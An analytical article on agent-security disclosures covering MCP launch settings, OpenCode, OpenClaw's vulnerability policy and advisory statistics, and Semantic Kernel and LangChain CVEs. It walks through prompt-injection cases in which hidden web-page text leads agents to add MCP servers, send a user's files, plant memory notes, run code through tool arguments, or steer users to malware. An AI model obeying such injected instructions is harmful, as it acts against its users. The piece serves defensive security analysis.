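|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | A logged-in user | CVE-2026-30623, patched |
| GPT Researcher | A user of its interface | CVE-2025-65720, reported |
| Langflow | Any visitor to an exposed instance | Acknowledged after 66 days |
| Windsurf | A web page, by way of the agent | CVE-2026-30615, reported |
| Cursor | The agent, if the user accepts its edit | "By design" |
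| Gemini CLI | The agent, with some action by the user | Known issue, no CVE ID |

Langflow is an open-source tool for building AI workflows, owned by IBM. OX Security found that a visitor could obtain a session token without logging in and then submit an MCP configuration that gave them control of the machine. OX found 915 Langflow instances on the public internet. It reported the flaw on 11 January and tried repeatedly to reach the maintainers. They first acknowledged it directly on 18 March, in the private report on GitHub. OX's list of CVE IDs does not include one for Langflow.

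Langflow's developers designed it for local use, so whoever put those 915 instances online shares the blame, but giving a session token to anyone who requests one is a fault in the application. This attack does not involve a model, and neither do most of OX's cases. They are ordinary failures to control who may configure a server, in products that happen to contain agents.

A flaw in Windsurf, a code editor with a built-in agent, is the only entry on OX's CVE list that starts with prompt injection. The agent could write to the file that lists the editor's MCP servers. In OX's demonstration, a web page contained hidden instructions for the agent to add a server. The agent changed the file without first showing the user the edit, and the editor immediately started the new "server". OX calls this a zero-click attack, although in its own account the user first visits the attacker's site and copies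 a prompt from it. The user did not have to approve anything after that.

OX considers Cursor, VS Code, Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI vulnerable too, but each requires some action by the user. Cursor's developers replied that users must accept any edit to the file. Google called the behaviour a known issue and planned no fix in the near term. In a second statement, quoted by ITPro, Anthropic gave a reason similar to Cursor's, saying the attack needs "explicit user permission for the file change". That answer is reasonable for a coding assistant, but it doesn't apply to GPT Researcher or Langflow, where the attacker submits the command and nobody else is asked to approve it.

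Cursor's developers have previously used approval to distinguish a vulnerability from a feature. Cantina points to an advisory they published for an attack in which injected text led the agent to add an MCP server to the configuration. They fixed it by preventing the agent from writing configuration files without approval.

This position depends on what the user sees. *Envade* (Luz, 2026) describes an installation dialogue for MCP servers in VS Code that showed five fields and silently installed five more, so the user's permission did not cover everything the editor installed. One click on a crafted link could let an attacker run code on the developer's machine.

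### A safer default, or a launcher that has to launch

OX's disclosures provide good evidence that developers keep connecting outside input to the SDK's launch settings. OX expects this to continue because nothing in the SDK alerts them and because, in the words of its researchers quoted by ITPro, "Developers are not security engineers". It concludes that the safeguard belongs in the SDK, where a single change would protect every product built on it.

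Flowise, another open-source tool for building agents, is OX's best evidence that leaving developers to secure command execution works poorly. Its maintainers knew the risk, permitted only certain commands and stripped out special characters. OX got past these controls in one step. flyingpenguin argues that this discredits Anthropic's position, since Flowise had done what Anthropic asks of developers. The example shows that filtering commands is hard, but Anthropic's engineers would face the same difficulty if they built a filter into the SDK.

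Hirschberg (2026), in *If "stdio" is a Vulnerability, So Is "git clone"*, makes the fullest case against OX. Hirschberg, chief technology officer of the security company ARMO, accepts that the research is sound and that the downstream projects had real bugs, but objects to calling the SDK's behaviour a vulnerability. Hirschberg argues that if a field that names a command is a critical flaw, several other tools have one too. Jupyter, the notebook software that data scientists use, has started programs named in very similar configuration files since about 2015. Docker, VS Code and the package manager npm also run commands that they find in files.

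Precedent doesn't show that a design is safe. The Shai-Hulud worm used npm's installation scripts, one of Hirschberg's own examples, to spread through more than 795 packages in late 2025. Hirschberg rates recent versions of pnpm, a rival package manager, as stronger on this point and recommends tools that run scripts only for dependencies on a trusted list. A program designed to run other people's code can evidently have a stricter default.

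The comparison with git clone is also looser than the title suggests, because developers expect to copy a repository without running what is in it. Hirschberg's discussion of Git is more careful. Git runs scripts called hooks, and nobody calls that a flaw. In 2024, however, researchers found that a crafted repository could plant a hook while someone was cloning it. This vulnerability, CVE-2024-32002, had a severity score of 9.0. The flaw was that an outsider's input could reach the hooks. By the same reasoning, GPT Researcher and Langflow had vulnerabilities and the SDK did not.

 

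Whether the SDK should have a safer default is a separate question. Hirschberg ranks MCP's protection in the middle of the tools compared, because Claude Desktop and Cursor ask the user to approve each server and must be restarted before it runs. But those protections come from the two hosts, not the SDK. GPT Researcher had no equivalent, and according to OX, Windsurf started the new server immediately.

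Hirschberg also notes that older tools assumed a person would review a configuration file before anything ran it, whereas an agent can write the file itself after reading hostile text. Later findings suggest that the problem extends beyond MCP. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reports eight flaws that could let a repository's Git configuration run commands through seven coding agents. Four of the flaws had no patch at publication.

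### Testing the allowlist and the "unsafe" flag

OX proposed that the SDK restrict commands to an allowlist, or that developers set a flag acknowledging that their application permits unsafe execution. In its full report, OX also asked for signed manifests in MCP marketplaces, after it had placed a harmless test server in nine of eleven marketplaces.

An allowlist of program names would achieve little, because many MCP servers start through general-purpose programs such as Python, which can run an attacker's code as easily as a developer's. OX's own cases include its researchers' bypass of Flowise's allowlist and a similar bypass in the agent framework Upsonic, covered by CVE-2026-30625.

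A list of complete commands is much stronger. Cantina recommends that the user pick an approved server from a catalogue and the platform look up the command. This would have stopped the attacks on GPT Researcher and Langflow, provided that users could not edit the catalogue. The SDK's maintainers cannot write a catalogue for every product, so most of the work would still fall to application developers. A product that lets people add any server would also have to give up that feature.

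The flag has a different limitation, which is that the SDK receives the command as text, and the text does not show whether a developer or a stranger wrote it. Requiring the flag only for commands from outside would leave developers to recognise them. If every command required it, developers would probably copy it into their code without much thought. OX Security's own sample sets the flag on a fixed, harmless command. A developer who wanted users to enter commands would switch it on, and the attack would work as before.

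The flag would still address OX's complaint that developers get no warning. After an update, applications would stop launching servers until someone made a decision, and reviewers could search for the setting. This would be worthwhile, but well short of the instant protection OX promised.

Neither measure fully solves the problem in Windsurf, where the agent could edit the configuration. Hirschberg prefers the approach of direnv, a tool that loads project settings. Direnv records a fingerprint of the file the user approved and requires new approval after any edit. This would catch an agent's change unless the agent could approve it itself.

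### The SDKs since April

Fixes since April have concentrated on remote connections. Releasebot's *MCP Python SDK Updates & Release Notes* (2026) describes version 2.3.0 of the Python SDK, released on 2 October, as mostly fixes, with changes to HTTP connections and sign-in. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp package* lists flaws in how the Python client followed redirects and fetched addresses chosen by a server. None of these changes restricts which program a STDIO client may start.

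On 20 October the MCP project published five advisories for the TypeScript SDK. According to Cornelißen's *MCP-SDK* (2026), the flaws affect HTTP connections but not servers that use only STDIO. Although the maintainers agree that the SDK is at fault, installing the update is not enough for three of the five, and developers must also change their own code or settings. One of these three flaws could send one client's responses to another.

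### OpenCode and the malicious server

OpenCode, an open-source coding agent from Anomaly, has faced two related disputes. In *The repository that runs code*, Santilli reported that version 1.1.25 started MCP servers named in a project's configuration file without asking the user. Opening a stranger's repository in OpenCode could therefore run the stranger's commands. The maintainers replied that their threat model did not cover this. Santilli respected the answer but published anyway, because developers tend to think of configuration as data.

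OpenCode's policy excludes malicious configuration files on the grounds that users control their own configuration. That reasoning is weak when the file comes with someone else's repository.

The second dispute concerned a remote server. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Flaw Lets Malicious MCP Servers Execute Code During Sign-In on Windows* (2026) explains that when a developer signs in to a remote MCP server, the server supplies the web address of the sign-in page. On Windows and the Windows Subsystem for Linux, OpenCode put this address in a PowerShell command without escaping it properly, so a malicious server could use it to run code on the developer's machine.

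The security company Pillar Security reported the flaw privately on 29 August. Anomaly fixed it on 28 September in version 1.18.33, describing the change as a refactor, and published no advisory. Pillar asked it to reconsider and request a CVE ID. Anomaly answered that malicious MCP servers fall outside its threat model. Pillar published its findings on 19 October.

Anomaly's policy places the MCP servers a user configures "outside our trust boundary". This usually means that input from those servers should be checked, but Anomaly uses it as a reason not to treat the result of that input as a vulnerability. The argument is partly convincing for a local server, but a remote server could not run code on the developer's machine without this flaw. The MCP project's own policy also distinguishes between local and remote servers in this way.

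Pillar's proposed severity score of 9.8 is also open to question. *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the attack needs no additional interaction during sign-in, but a developer has to begin the sign-in. Under CVSS 3.1, requiring a user's action lowers a score of 9.8 to 8.8, which is still serious.

In July 2025 a bug in mcp-remote, a program that connects local clients to remote MCP servers, received CVE-2025-6514. OpenCode's nearly identical flaw had no CVE ID when The Hacker News reported it on 22 October, so scanners could not flag the affected versions, 1.0.137 to 1.18.32, and developers had to check the version number themselves.

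## OpenClaw's security policy and its 470 advisories

Anomaly rejected Pillar's report by citing a few lines in OpenCode's policy. The maintainers of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, have written a much longer policy on what they accept as a vulnerability, and they use it to sort an unusually large number of reports.

OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer or server and takes requests through messaging apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. It can run operating-system commands, read and write files, fetch web pages and send messages in the user's name. According to *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026), it first appeared in November 2025 as Clawdbot, became Moltbot in January after a trademark dispute, and took its current name on 29 January 2026. Within weeks, more than 200,000 GitHub users had starred it. An attacker also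 used a compromised release of Cline, a coding agent, to install OpenClaw.

The central program is the gateway, which checks who is connecting and passes messages between the apps, the model and the machine where commands run. The person who runs a gateway is called its operator.

### From one line to a trust model

OpenClaw's maintainers added a list of exclusions to their SECURITY.md file on 30 January. In the 8 February version, the list had three entries: exposure to the public internet, uses that the documentation advises against, and "Prompt injection attacks". The policy did not explain the last entry, which, read literally, excluded every attack that began with hostile text, even one that exploited a defect in OpenClaw's own code.

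Over the following weeks the maintainers added a list of details that every report must contain, then a description of who counts as trusted. For a while the policy contained both this description and the line that excluded prompt injection without qualification. By March the maintainers had narrowed the exclusion to "prompt-injection-only attacks", meaning attacks that do not also bypass a policy, authentication or sandbox boundary. OpenClaw's founder later wrote in a blog post that the project had needed "a triage tool, not a magical sandbox".

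OpenClaw's *Security Policy* assumes one trusted operator for each gateway. Anyone who logs in to the gateway or can change its configuration files counts as that operator. If two people share a gateway, the maintainers regard it as expected behaviour that one can read the other's conversations. In a shared Slack workspace, anyone who can message the agent can direct it to do anything it has permission to do. People who do not trust each other need separate gateways.

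The model, on the other hand, is "not a trusted principal". A principal is a party whose authority a system recognises, and the maintainers assume that hostile content can manipulate this one. That is close to David C's view of the model as a confusable deputy, and it means that protection has to come from outside the model. The policy names five sources of it:

- trust in the host machine and its configuration
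- authentication, which controls who can connect
- tool policy, which controls which tools an agent may use
- sandboxing, which confines the tools to an isolated environment
- execution approvals, which check a command against a list or ask a person before it runs

The rule follows from this list. Prompt injection alone "is not a vulnerability report unless it crosses one of those boundaries".

This is a clear improvement on the February line because it distinguishes a susceptible model from a defect in the framework. It also lets maintainers test for a defect by reading the code that should have stopped a command and checking whether it works.

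The policy is less clear about approvals. It lists them as boundaries but elsewhere describes them as guardrails against accidental commands, and the exclusion mentions only policy, authentication and the sandbox. The published advisories are a better guide, because in them the maintainers treat ways to bypass an approval check as vulnerabilities.

### Three invented reports

Suppose an operator asks OpenClaw to summarise a web page. Hidden text on the page tells the agent to send a tax return from the operator's documents folder to a stranger. The agent's tools can read that folder and send messages, so it sends the tax return. A researcher reproduces the attack and reports it.

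Under the policy, the maintainers would close this report even though the operator has lost the tax return. Nobody got around the login, the tool policy permitted both actions, and no sandbox or approval check failed. The maintainers acknowledge in OpenClaw's documentation that prompt injection "is not solved" and that hostile text can arrive in anything the agent reads, even if only the operator can message it. They suggest giving untrusted pages to a separate agent without tools, which passes a summary to the main one. This lowers the risk, but the summary can still repeat a hostile instruction.

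A researcher could point out that the CVE definition covers violations of implicit security policies as well as written ones. A user who asks for a summary has surely not agreed to send their tax return to a stranger. But OpenClaw's written policy addresses this case directly, and a CNA would probably give it more weight.

Now suppose the operator has turned on approvals, so that any command not on a list needs a person's consent. The same web page leads the agent to request an unlisted command, written so that the check wrongly treats it as a listed one, and the command runs without anyone being asked. The maintainers would accept this report. The model is as susceptible to prompt injection as before, but this time OpenClaw's code failed to enforce a restriction the operator had set, and the maintainers can fix that code.

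OSV's *GHSA-3c6h-g97w-fg78* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes a real case much like this. A command could skip OpenClaw's approval check because of how one of its options was written. The vulnerability affects only operators who use an allowlist of commands, and it has a severity score of 8.8.

The maintainers applied the same reasoning to the gateway's settings in May. OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026) describes how a manipulated model could save unsafe changes through a tool that only the owner's agent can use. The maintainers rated the flaw high even though owners are trusted, because the model is not a trusted principal and the faulty check was meant to keep it from using the operator's authority. The gateway now refuses any change an agent requests unless it is on a short list.

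In the last invented report, an attacker edits MEMORY.md, a file of notes that OpenClaw reads in later sessions, and the agent eventually follows a note the attacker planted. The maintainers would close this report too. They use almost the same case as an example in their policy, reasoning that anyone who can edit memory files has already crossed the operator boundary.

Trusting the memory files is sound if the attacker has already broken into the computer, since they could then do much more damage than editing a note. The reasoning is much weaker if the attacker never had access and instead used a web page to get the agent to write the note. The memory files are in the workspace, where the agent can normally write, so the maintainers distrust the model but trust files that it can change. An attack that would have ended with the session can then persist without breaching any boundary listed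 in the policy, unless the operator had restricted writing to those files.

The settings advisory describes a similar attack, in which a manipulated model changes something stored permanently. The maintainers accepted it because their check on the settings was defective. Ordinary memory writes have no equivalent check, so a researcher has nothing to bypass.

### What the boundaries protect with the sandbox off

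The same difficulty affects most new installations. According to OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*, the sandbox is optional, and without it the tools run directly on the host machine. OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, a documentation page from September, says that commands on the host run without approval prompts by default, and calls this "intentional UX" (user experience). The security policy excludes reports whose only complaint is that commands run on the host while the sandbox is off.

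A default installation keeps strangers from talking to the agent. The gateway requires authentication and listens only for connections from the same machine. If an unknown person sends the agent a private message, they receive a pairing code, and the agent ignores them until the operator approves the code. These protections do not apply to a hostile web page that the operator asked the agent to read. Tool policy can help with that if the operator has used it to remove the dangerous tools.

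Under the boundary rule, OpenClaw has a high-severity vulnerability if a web page causes a forbidden command to run on a carefully configured installation. The same page can cause the same command to run on a default installation, but this doesn't count as a vulnerability because there was no check to get past. Careful operators therefore learn from advisories when one of their precautions has failed, while operators who took no precautions get no advisory even though they are more exposed.

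One drawback of an advisory for the missing sandbox is that scanners would flag every version until the default changed. A CNA could also decline to assign a CVE ID under the CVE rules on well-documented defaults, but only if the documentation is consistent.

OpenClaw's published descriptions of its default for running commands are inconsistent. On the project's trust page, a public account of its security programme, the maintainers state that commands missing from the allowlist are denied by default and that the user is asked for approval. OSV's *GHSA-7f4q-9rqh-x36p*, an advisory for releases up to 2026.2.21-2, also gives denial as the default. The documentation from May and September describes the opposite. The maintainers probably changed the default and did not update the trust page. An operator who relied on that page would expect a prompt that never appears. Under the CVE guidance on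 defaults, CNAs should take this kind of surprise seriously.

The defaults also weaken part of the founder's complaint about *Agents of Chaos*, a February paper in which twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks. The founder objects that the researchers gave the agents broad shell access, disabled the guardrails and used no sandbox, then presented the failures as what users get out of the box. The complaint about the guardrails is fair, but OpenClaw does run without a sandbox by default.

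OpenClaw 2.0, released in August, did not change this. TechSpot reports that sandboxing is still off by default, though the release added one-time approvals that expire when an automation starts behaving differently. The release also introduced shared sessions, which let an administrator allow other people to watch or direct a running agent. Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* notes that the developers do not consider the sharing controls a security boundary. The one-operator model therefore still applies, even when several people share an agent.

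An assistant that cannot reach the user's files and accounts is of little use, which is an obvious reason to leave the restrictions off. Scientific American's *OpenClaw* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, who leads security at OpenClaw, as saying of security boundaries that AI agents "tear all of that down by design". Shea-Blymyer, a researcher interviewed by Fortune (2026), sees the same tension between access and danger. Shea-Blymyer credits the project with trying to keep users aware of the risks, but thinks most average users are unlikely to fully understand them. If that is right, documenting a default helps settle how much a security report matters but does little to protect users who keep that default.

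### A trust page with nothing out of scope

The policy refers researchers to the trust page for full reporting instructions. According to that page, the security programme covers the entire OpenClaw ecosystem and "Nothing is out of scope". The page's threat model, a list of possible attacks, begins with direct and indirect prompt injection.

The two documents can be reconciled. The trust page mostly lists components, such as the phone apps, the documentation site and ClawHub (the project's marketplace for skills, which are add-ons containing instructions for the agent), while the policy lists kinds of report. The maintainers can therefore study injection in every component and still refuse reports that show only injection. The trust page doesn't explain this, so a researcher who starts there could spend days preparing a report that the maintainers will close.

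The trust page also includes third-party plugins in its scope, but the policy treats an installed plugin as trusted code with the same privileges as OpenClaw itself. Under a March version of the policy, a report about a plugin must show a boundary bypass, such as a plugin that loads without authentication. Malicious behaviour by a plugin that the operator chose to install is not enough.

The maintainers also promise a first response to critical reports within 24 hours and aim to release a fix within seven days. Their examples of critical flaws include remote code execution, in which an attacker runs code on someone else's machine. For the victim, a web page that makes the agent run a command has the same effect, but the policy would exclude it if no boundary failed. A sentence on the trust page explaining how the boundary rule applies to its promises would remove most of the confusion.

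### The acceptance gate

The policy asks for eight items in every report, including a technical reproduction, the demonstrated impact and advice on how to fix the flaw. Its "report acceptance gate" sets further conditions for the fastest handling. Researchers should:

- identify the exact file, function and lines in the current code
- state which version they tested and supply a demonstration that works on the latest one
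- show harm that involves one of the documented trust boundaries
- confirm that the attack does not depend on hostile operators sharing a gateway
- explain why none of the exclusions applies

Maintainers may close a report that omits these things. They introduced the requirements because AI scanners generate so many findings, a problem OpenClaw shares with many open-source projects. They explain on the trust page that asking reporters to propose a fix filters out people who do not understand the issue.

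According to the founder's figures, GitHub listed 1,309 advisories for OpenClaw between 10 January and 30 April 2026, or about twelve a day, counting both private reports and published notices. The maintainers had published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. They closed a higher share of the reports labelled critical, 95 of 109. The founder's examples of bad reports include "plugins execute code" and a complaint that someone who already has the access token can do harm.

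These figures are good evidence of overload but weaker evidence about the quality of the reports, because "invalid" covers both invented flaws and real attacks that the policy excludes. The tax return report would count as invalid, as would a report about a function that does not exist.

AI-generated reports can also be right. AISLE, a security company, says its autonomous AI system found 15 of the first 73 disclosed vulnerabilities, more than any other source at the time. The gate sensibly screens reports by their content, regardless of who or what wrote them.

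The policy's conditions suit defects in code better than prompt injection. A researcher who finds a faulty approval check can name the function and the lines, but the tax return case has no faulty lines because every function did what its developers intended. A researcher with a new and reliable injection technique would struggle to complete the form, even though the technique might be worth knowing about.

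OpenClaw pays researchers little or nothing for their reports. Under its security policy, it has no bug bounty programme and no budget for paid reports, and it asks researchers to send proposed code changes. On the trust page, the maintainers offer to consider bounties for serious findings case by case, so researchers cannot tell in advance whether payment is possible. Researchers still submit reports, and the founder attributes many of them to the prestige of a CVE ID. The founder would give more credit to researchers who also fix what they find.

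### The Texas A&M study

Suwansathit and colleagues at Texas A&M University classified 470 advisories filed between 31 January and 15 April 2026. They describe three waves. A coordinated audit produced 73 advisories by 16 February, another 150 followed later that month while the maintainers were still merging earlier fixes, and 247 more arrived from March to mid-April. They assigned each advisory to the component where the vulnerable operation took place.

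| Component | Its job | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway connections | Authenticate callers and route requests | 121 | 25.7% |
| Messaging channels | Receive messages and check senders | 119 | 25.3% |
| Execution policy | Decide which commands may run | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tool dispatch | Turn the model's tool calls into actions | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container boundary | Confine tools in the sandbox | 39 | 8.3% |
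| Plugins and skills | Load third-party extensions | 28 | 6.0% |
| Agent's context window | Hold everything the model reads | 11 | 2.3% |
| Host system, model provider and links between agents | Connect OpenClaw to its surroundings | 6 | 1.3% |

Most of the advisories describe familiar software mistakes. In the messaging channels, for example, OpenClaw often recognised approved senders by display name or username. Anyone on Nextcloud Talk could change their display name to match an approved one and start giving the agent instructions. The developers had made the same mistake separately for several messaging platforms, and an early snapshot of the data already contained 13 advisories for it. The Telegram code had an automated test to check that a message from an approved username was accepted. The fix changed the test to check that the message is blocked.

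The execution policy had a different recurring weakness. It identified commands by their text, but the same command can be written in many ways, and researchers kept finding forms that were identified incorrectly. The approval advisory with a score of 8.8 is an example of this weakness.

Suwansathit and colleagues argue that such flaws recur because OpenClaw decides whom to trust separately in each part of the code. They also combined three advisories, each rated moderate or high, into a complete path from a model's tool call to running code on the host. In an early step, a tool argument let the model choose the address the gateway's client connected to. The client sent its credentials when it connected, so an attacker who controlled that address would receive them.

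A related flaw appeared months after that fix. GitLab's *GHSA-grc3-2j34-p6gm* (2026), an advisory from July, describes another feature that could send gateway credentials to an address supplied by the model, this time on the same machine. This supports the researchers' view that repairs in one place leave similar mistakes elsewhere. It also shows a limit of scoring each advisory separately, since an operator who postpones a moderate fix may be leaving one part of a serious attack in place. (An audit by Trail of Bits found 24 more flaws, none of them critical, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026).)

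### Whether 2.3% reflects the risk

Only 11 of the 470 advisories concern the agent's context window, where prompt injection takes effect. For several reasons, this small share does not mean that injection is a minor part of OpenClaw's security problem.

Suwansathit and colleagues could classify only existing advisories, and the maintainers had been excluding prompt injection in some form since the end of January. The founder counted 535 published advisories by 30 April, which suggests that most or all of the 470 were published and would leave out the 746 closed reports. The maintainers list injection-only reports among the common false positives but have not published a count of them. If a tenth of the closed reports were injection-only, that would be about 75, nearly seven times the number in the study's context window category.

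The classification method lowers the share further because it classifies each advisory by where the vulnerable operation is. An advisory counts under execution policy if injected text gets a command past an approval check, and under the gateway if a manipulated model sends credentials to an attacker through it. The 11 prompt injection advisories are those where the main fault was in how text reached the model. Some of the other 459 therefore describe flaws that an attacker would most easily reach by prompt injection.

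Four of the examples that Suwansathit and colleagues discuss illustrate this kind of fault. In one, OpenClaw added information about a Slack channel to the system prompt, which is reserved for the developer's own instructions. In the others, hostile text could arrive through log headers, the names of linked resources or file paths. The maintainers could fix all four by changing where the text went or how the software handled it, so some injection flaws can be fixed without making the model more resistant.

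The number of advisories is also a poor measure of risk. One mistaken assumption about display names produced 13 advisories because the developers had repeated it in many places. The model's tendency to follow planted instructions affects every installation but might produce one advisory or none.

One of the study's most serious cases fits poorly into the advisory system. Someone published a skill on ClawHub that supposedly provided financial data. Its instructions led the agent to tell users they had to install another program, which was malware. The attack did not require a flaw in OpenClaw's command checks, because the user ran the program on the agent's advice. The person who discovered the attack reported it in an ordinary GitHub issue.

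The 2.3% therefore mostly reflects the filing rule and the method of classification. This does not show that injection is the largest risk, since the flaws in authentication and sender checks were real and some let attackers in without involving the model. To compare these risks, researchers would need to know why the maintainers closed each of the 746 reports. Publishing a total for each reason, with injection-only attacks counted separately from false claims, would show how much the rule excludes without revealing secrets.

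## Semantic Kernel and LangChain, where model output reached code

OpenClaw's maintainers accept a prompt injection report if the attack also gets past a boundary in their own software. Several recent CVEs in Microsoft's and LangChain's frameworks for building agents would meet that condition. In each one, the framework used model-written text as program code, a file path or one of its own internal objects. The maintainers could find the faulty lines and release a fix.

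### A hotel search that ran code

Semantic Kernel is Microsoft's open-source framework for building agents. In May, Microsoft (2026) described two flaws its researchers had found in it, CVE-2026-26030 and CVE-2026-25592.

To demonstrate CVE-2026-26030, the researchers built an agent that finds hotels. The agent kept hotel records in Semantic Kernel's In-Memory Vector Store, which holds data in the program's memory and searches for entries similar in meaning to a query. When a user asks for hotels in Paris, the model calls the search function with "Paris" as the city. The framework filters out hotels in other cities, then ranks the rest by similarity.

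The flaw was in how Semantic Kernel filtered hotels by city. It pasted the model's argument into a line of Python that compared each hotel's city with the requested one, and then ran that line. The argument "Paris" produces a harmless comparison, but an argument with the right punctuation could end the comparison early and add an attacker's code. This is the same mistake that allows SQL injection, with Python in place of database commands.

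The framework's developers had foreseen the danger. Before running the line, Semantic Kernel checked that it was a single expression, compared it against a list of dangerous names and blocked access to Python's built-in functions. The researchers bypassed these protections because the list was incomplete and Python has other ways to reach powerful functions.

An attacker therefore only had to influence the value the model passed as the city. In the demonstration, a single typed prompt started a program on the machine running the agent. Hostile text in a document could presumably do the same if the agent read it before searching. In both cases the model would be working normally, since it is meant to fill in a tool's arguments. Microsoft concludes that developers must treat any argument a model can influence as if an attacker had written it.

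The patch, in version 1.39.4 of Semantic Kernel's Python package, reverses the check so that it permits only listed kinds of expression and listed function calls. The check still blocks the attributes that attackers use to reach powerful classes.

### A download function the model could call

CVE-2026-25592 is a flaw in the .NET version of Semantic Kernel's SessionsPythonPlugin, which lets an agent run Python code in a sandbox in Microsoft's cloud, separate from the host machine where the agent runs. Helper functions on the host move files in and out of the sandbox. Someone had accidentally marked the download function as a tool, so the framework offered it to the model. The model could then choose where on the host to save a file, and nothing checked the location.

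Injected text could lead the model to write a script inside the sandbox and then download it to the host's Windows Startup folder. Windows would run the script the next time someone signed in. In both the .NET and Python versions, the upload function accepted any path on the host, so an attacker could have login keys copied into the sandbox.

Microsoft removed the marking, so the model can no longer call the download function. Developers can still call it from their own code, but the file's destination now has to pass a check. Developers have to turn on the equivalent protection for uploads.

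Preventing the model from calling the function is a more convincing fix than the one for the hotel search, because nobody has to anticipate every dangerous argument.

### What the advisories told users

The official notices describe the route of attack in much less detail than Microsoft's post. GitHub's *GHSA-2WW3-72RP-WPP4* (2026), the advisory for the download flaw, appeared on 6 February. Its title mentions "AI Agent Function Calling", but the text does not mention prompt injection. It includes a workaround for anyone who can't upgrade, which is to add a filter that checks the file path before either transfer function runs.

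NVD's *CVE-2026-25592* (2026), an early entry in the US government's vulnerability database, listed 1.70.0 as the fixed .NET version. The correct version is 1.71.0, so a team that upgraded promptly, relying on that entry, could have installed a version without the fix.

The advisory's title and text cover only the .NET version, but the list that scanners read also includes versions of the Python package before 1.39.3, so a Python developer could receive an alert that the advisory does not explain. The Python package is probably listed because of the upload flaw, although Microsoft's instructions for checking exposure to this CVE mention only .NET. Upgrading only to 1.39.3 would leave the hotel-search flaw in place. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-531* (2026), the corresponding record in the Python advisory database, did not appear until 29 June.

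The official CVE record for the hotel-search flaw, MITRE's *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026), was published on 19 February. It does not mention models or prompts, and its workaround is to avoid the In-Memory Vector Store in production. It gives a severity score of 10, although the ratings it lists produce a score of 9.9.

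Microsoft's March advisory, *CVE-2026-26030* (2026), gives the correct score but rates exploitation as unlikely. It describes an attacker who sends a crafted filter to an application that lets users submit filters. The hotel agent's users only ask questions, and the framework builds the filter from the model's answer. A team running a similar agent could read the advisory carefully and conclude that the flaw did not affect their agent.

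None of these notices uses CWE-1427, the category for prompt injection. GitHub filed the download flaw under path traversal (failing to keep a file path inside permitted folders). It filed the hotel-search flaw under code injection, while Microsoft filed that flaw under "exposed dangerous method or function". These categories describe the programming mistakes accurately, but anyone who counts CWE-1427 records to estimate how often prompt injection leads to a CVE will miss both flaws.

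Microsoft did not publish advice on checking for past attacks until the May post, eleven weeks after the CVE record for the hotel-search flaw. It recommends working out when each agent ran a vulnerable version, then searching that period for unexpected programs, outbound connections and signs that an attacker had set up lasting access to the machine. It advises anyone who finds them to treat the host as potentially compromised and replace every credential the agent could reach.

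The advice is good, but the ready-made searches in the post cover only the previous 30 days. A team that patched in February and ran the searches in May would be examining a period when it was no longer vulnerable. The searches also look for suspicious programs started by the agent, but Windows itself would start a script planted in the Startup folder.

### Where LangChain puts the developer's responsibility

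LangChain, the company that maintains the popular agent framework of the same name, advises developers in its documentation to assume that a model may use its access in any way the permissions allow. For example, a model with a database login that can delete records may delete them. It also recommends using narrow permissions and sandboxes together, because better prompts and training only reduce the odds of a mistake.

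LangChain's reporting rules follow from this, though the company has rewritten them several times. An October 2025 version excluded tools from bounties because the tools interact with the real world and LangChain expected developers to understand the consequences. In February 2026, LangChain was proposing to replace a policy that divided its code as follows.

| Code | Reports accepted | Bounty |
|---|---|---|
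| Core libraries, including langchain-core and langgraph | Yes | Possible |
| Popular integrations that LangChain maintains | Yes | Possible |
| langchain-community | Yes | No |
| Code documented with security notices | Case by case, but probably not | Unlikely |
| langchain-experimental and example applications | No | No |

The entry on security notices ties eligibility directly to documentation, on the reasoning that developers who ignore a clear warning are responsible for the result. That is fair when the danger is inherent in the feature's purpose, as with a tool that runs commands, but less fair when the warning covers a mistake the maintainers could fix. Adding a notice is easier than fixing the code, and it makes a report less likely to succeed. LangChain also cautions that code in its experimental package may be unsafe even without a notice, so neither the presence nor the absence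 of a warning there helps a researcher.

LangChain's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated 9 February 2026, usually excludes prompt injection "without demonstrated exploitability". This wording does not specify whether a demonstration has to exploit the framework or only manipulate the model's output. The current rules, on the reporting platform Intigriti, accept prompt injection only as "the delivery mechanism for exploiting an actual vulnerability in a framework's code". They exclude faults in the developer's own code and flaws that appear only when someone has relaxed a secure default.

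The Intigriti rules omit the clause on security notices and instead refer researchers to the threat models in some repositories, which list risks the maintainers have already accepted. In April, Kennedy (2026) proposed draft threat models for two LangChain packages. One covers a shell tool that passes commands written by the model to the operating system without checking them. The draft describes this as "by design" and relies on separate execution policies to isolate the tool.

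An attacker who controls the model could run commands through the shell tool or, before the patch, through Semantic Kernel's hotel search. Only a developer who installs the shell tool has chosen to let a model run commands. This is a sensible distinction, provided that the documentation accurately describes what a tool can do. One reviewer of Kennedy's draft objected to a passage that presented a sandbox for text templates as a safeguard, because the sandbox was weaker than most users realised.

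The Intigriti page also describes a programme without bounties but reports $13,250 in total payouts. It lists 25 of 190 submissions as accepted.

### Testing the rule on CVE-2025-68664

A flaw in langchain-core from December 2025 makes it harder to divide responsibility between the framework and the developer, because an attack could pass through the model, the framework and the developer's application.

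LangChain often saves its internal objects as text and rebuilds them later, for example when it streams events or stores a conversation. It marks the saved objects with a reserved key, "lc", so that the loading code can recognise them. The saving code failed to alter ordinary data that contained the same key, so the loading code could rebuild an attacker's data as a genuine LangChain object.

The attacker could supply that data through the model. A model's response includes additional fields besides the visible answer, and prompt injection can influence what they contain. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-373* (2026), which reproduces the full advisory, describes these fields as the most common route for the attack. If the application streamed the response using an affected function, LangChain would save and reload the fields automatically.

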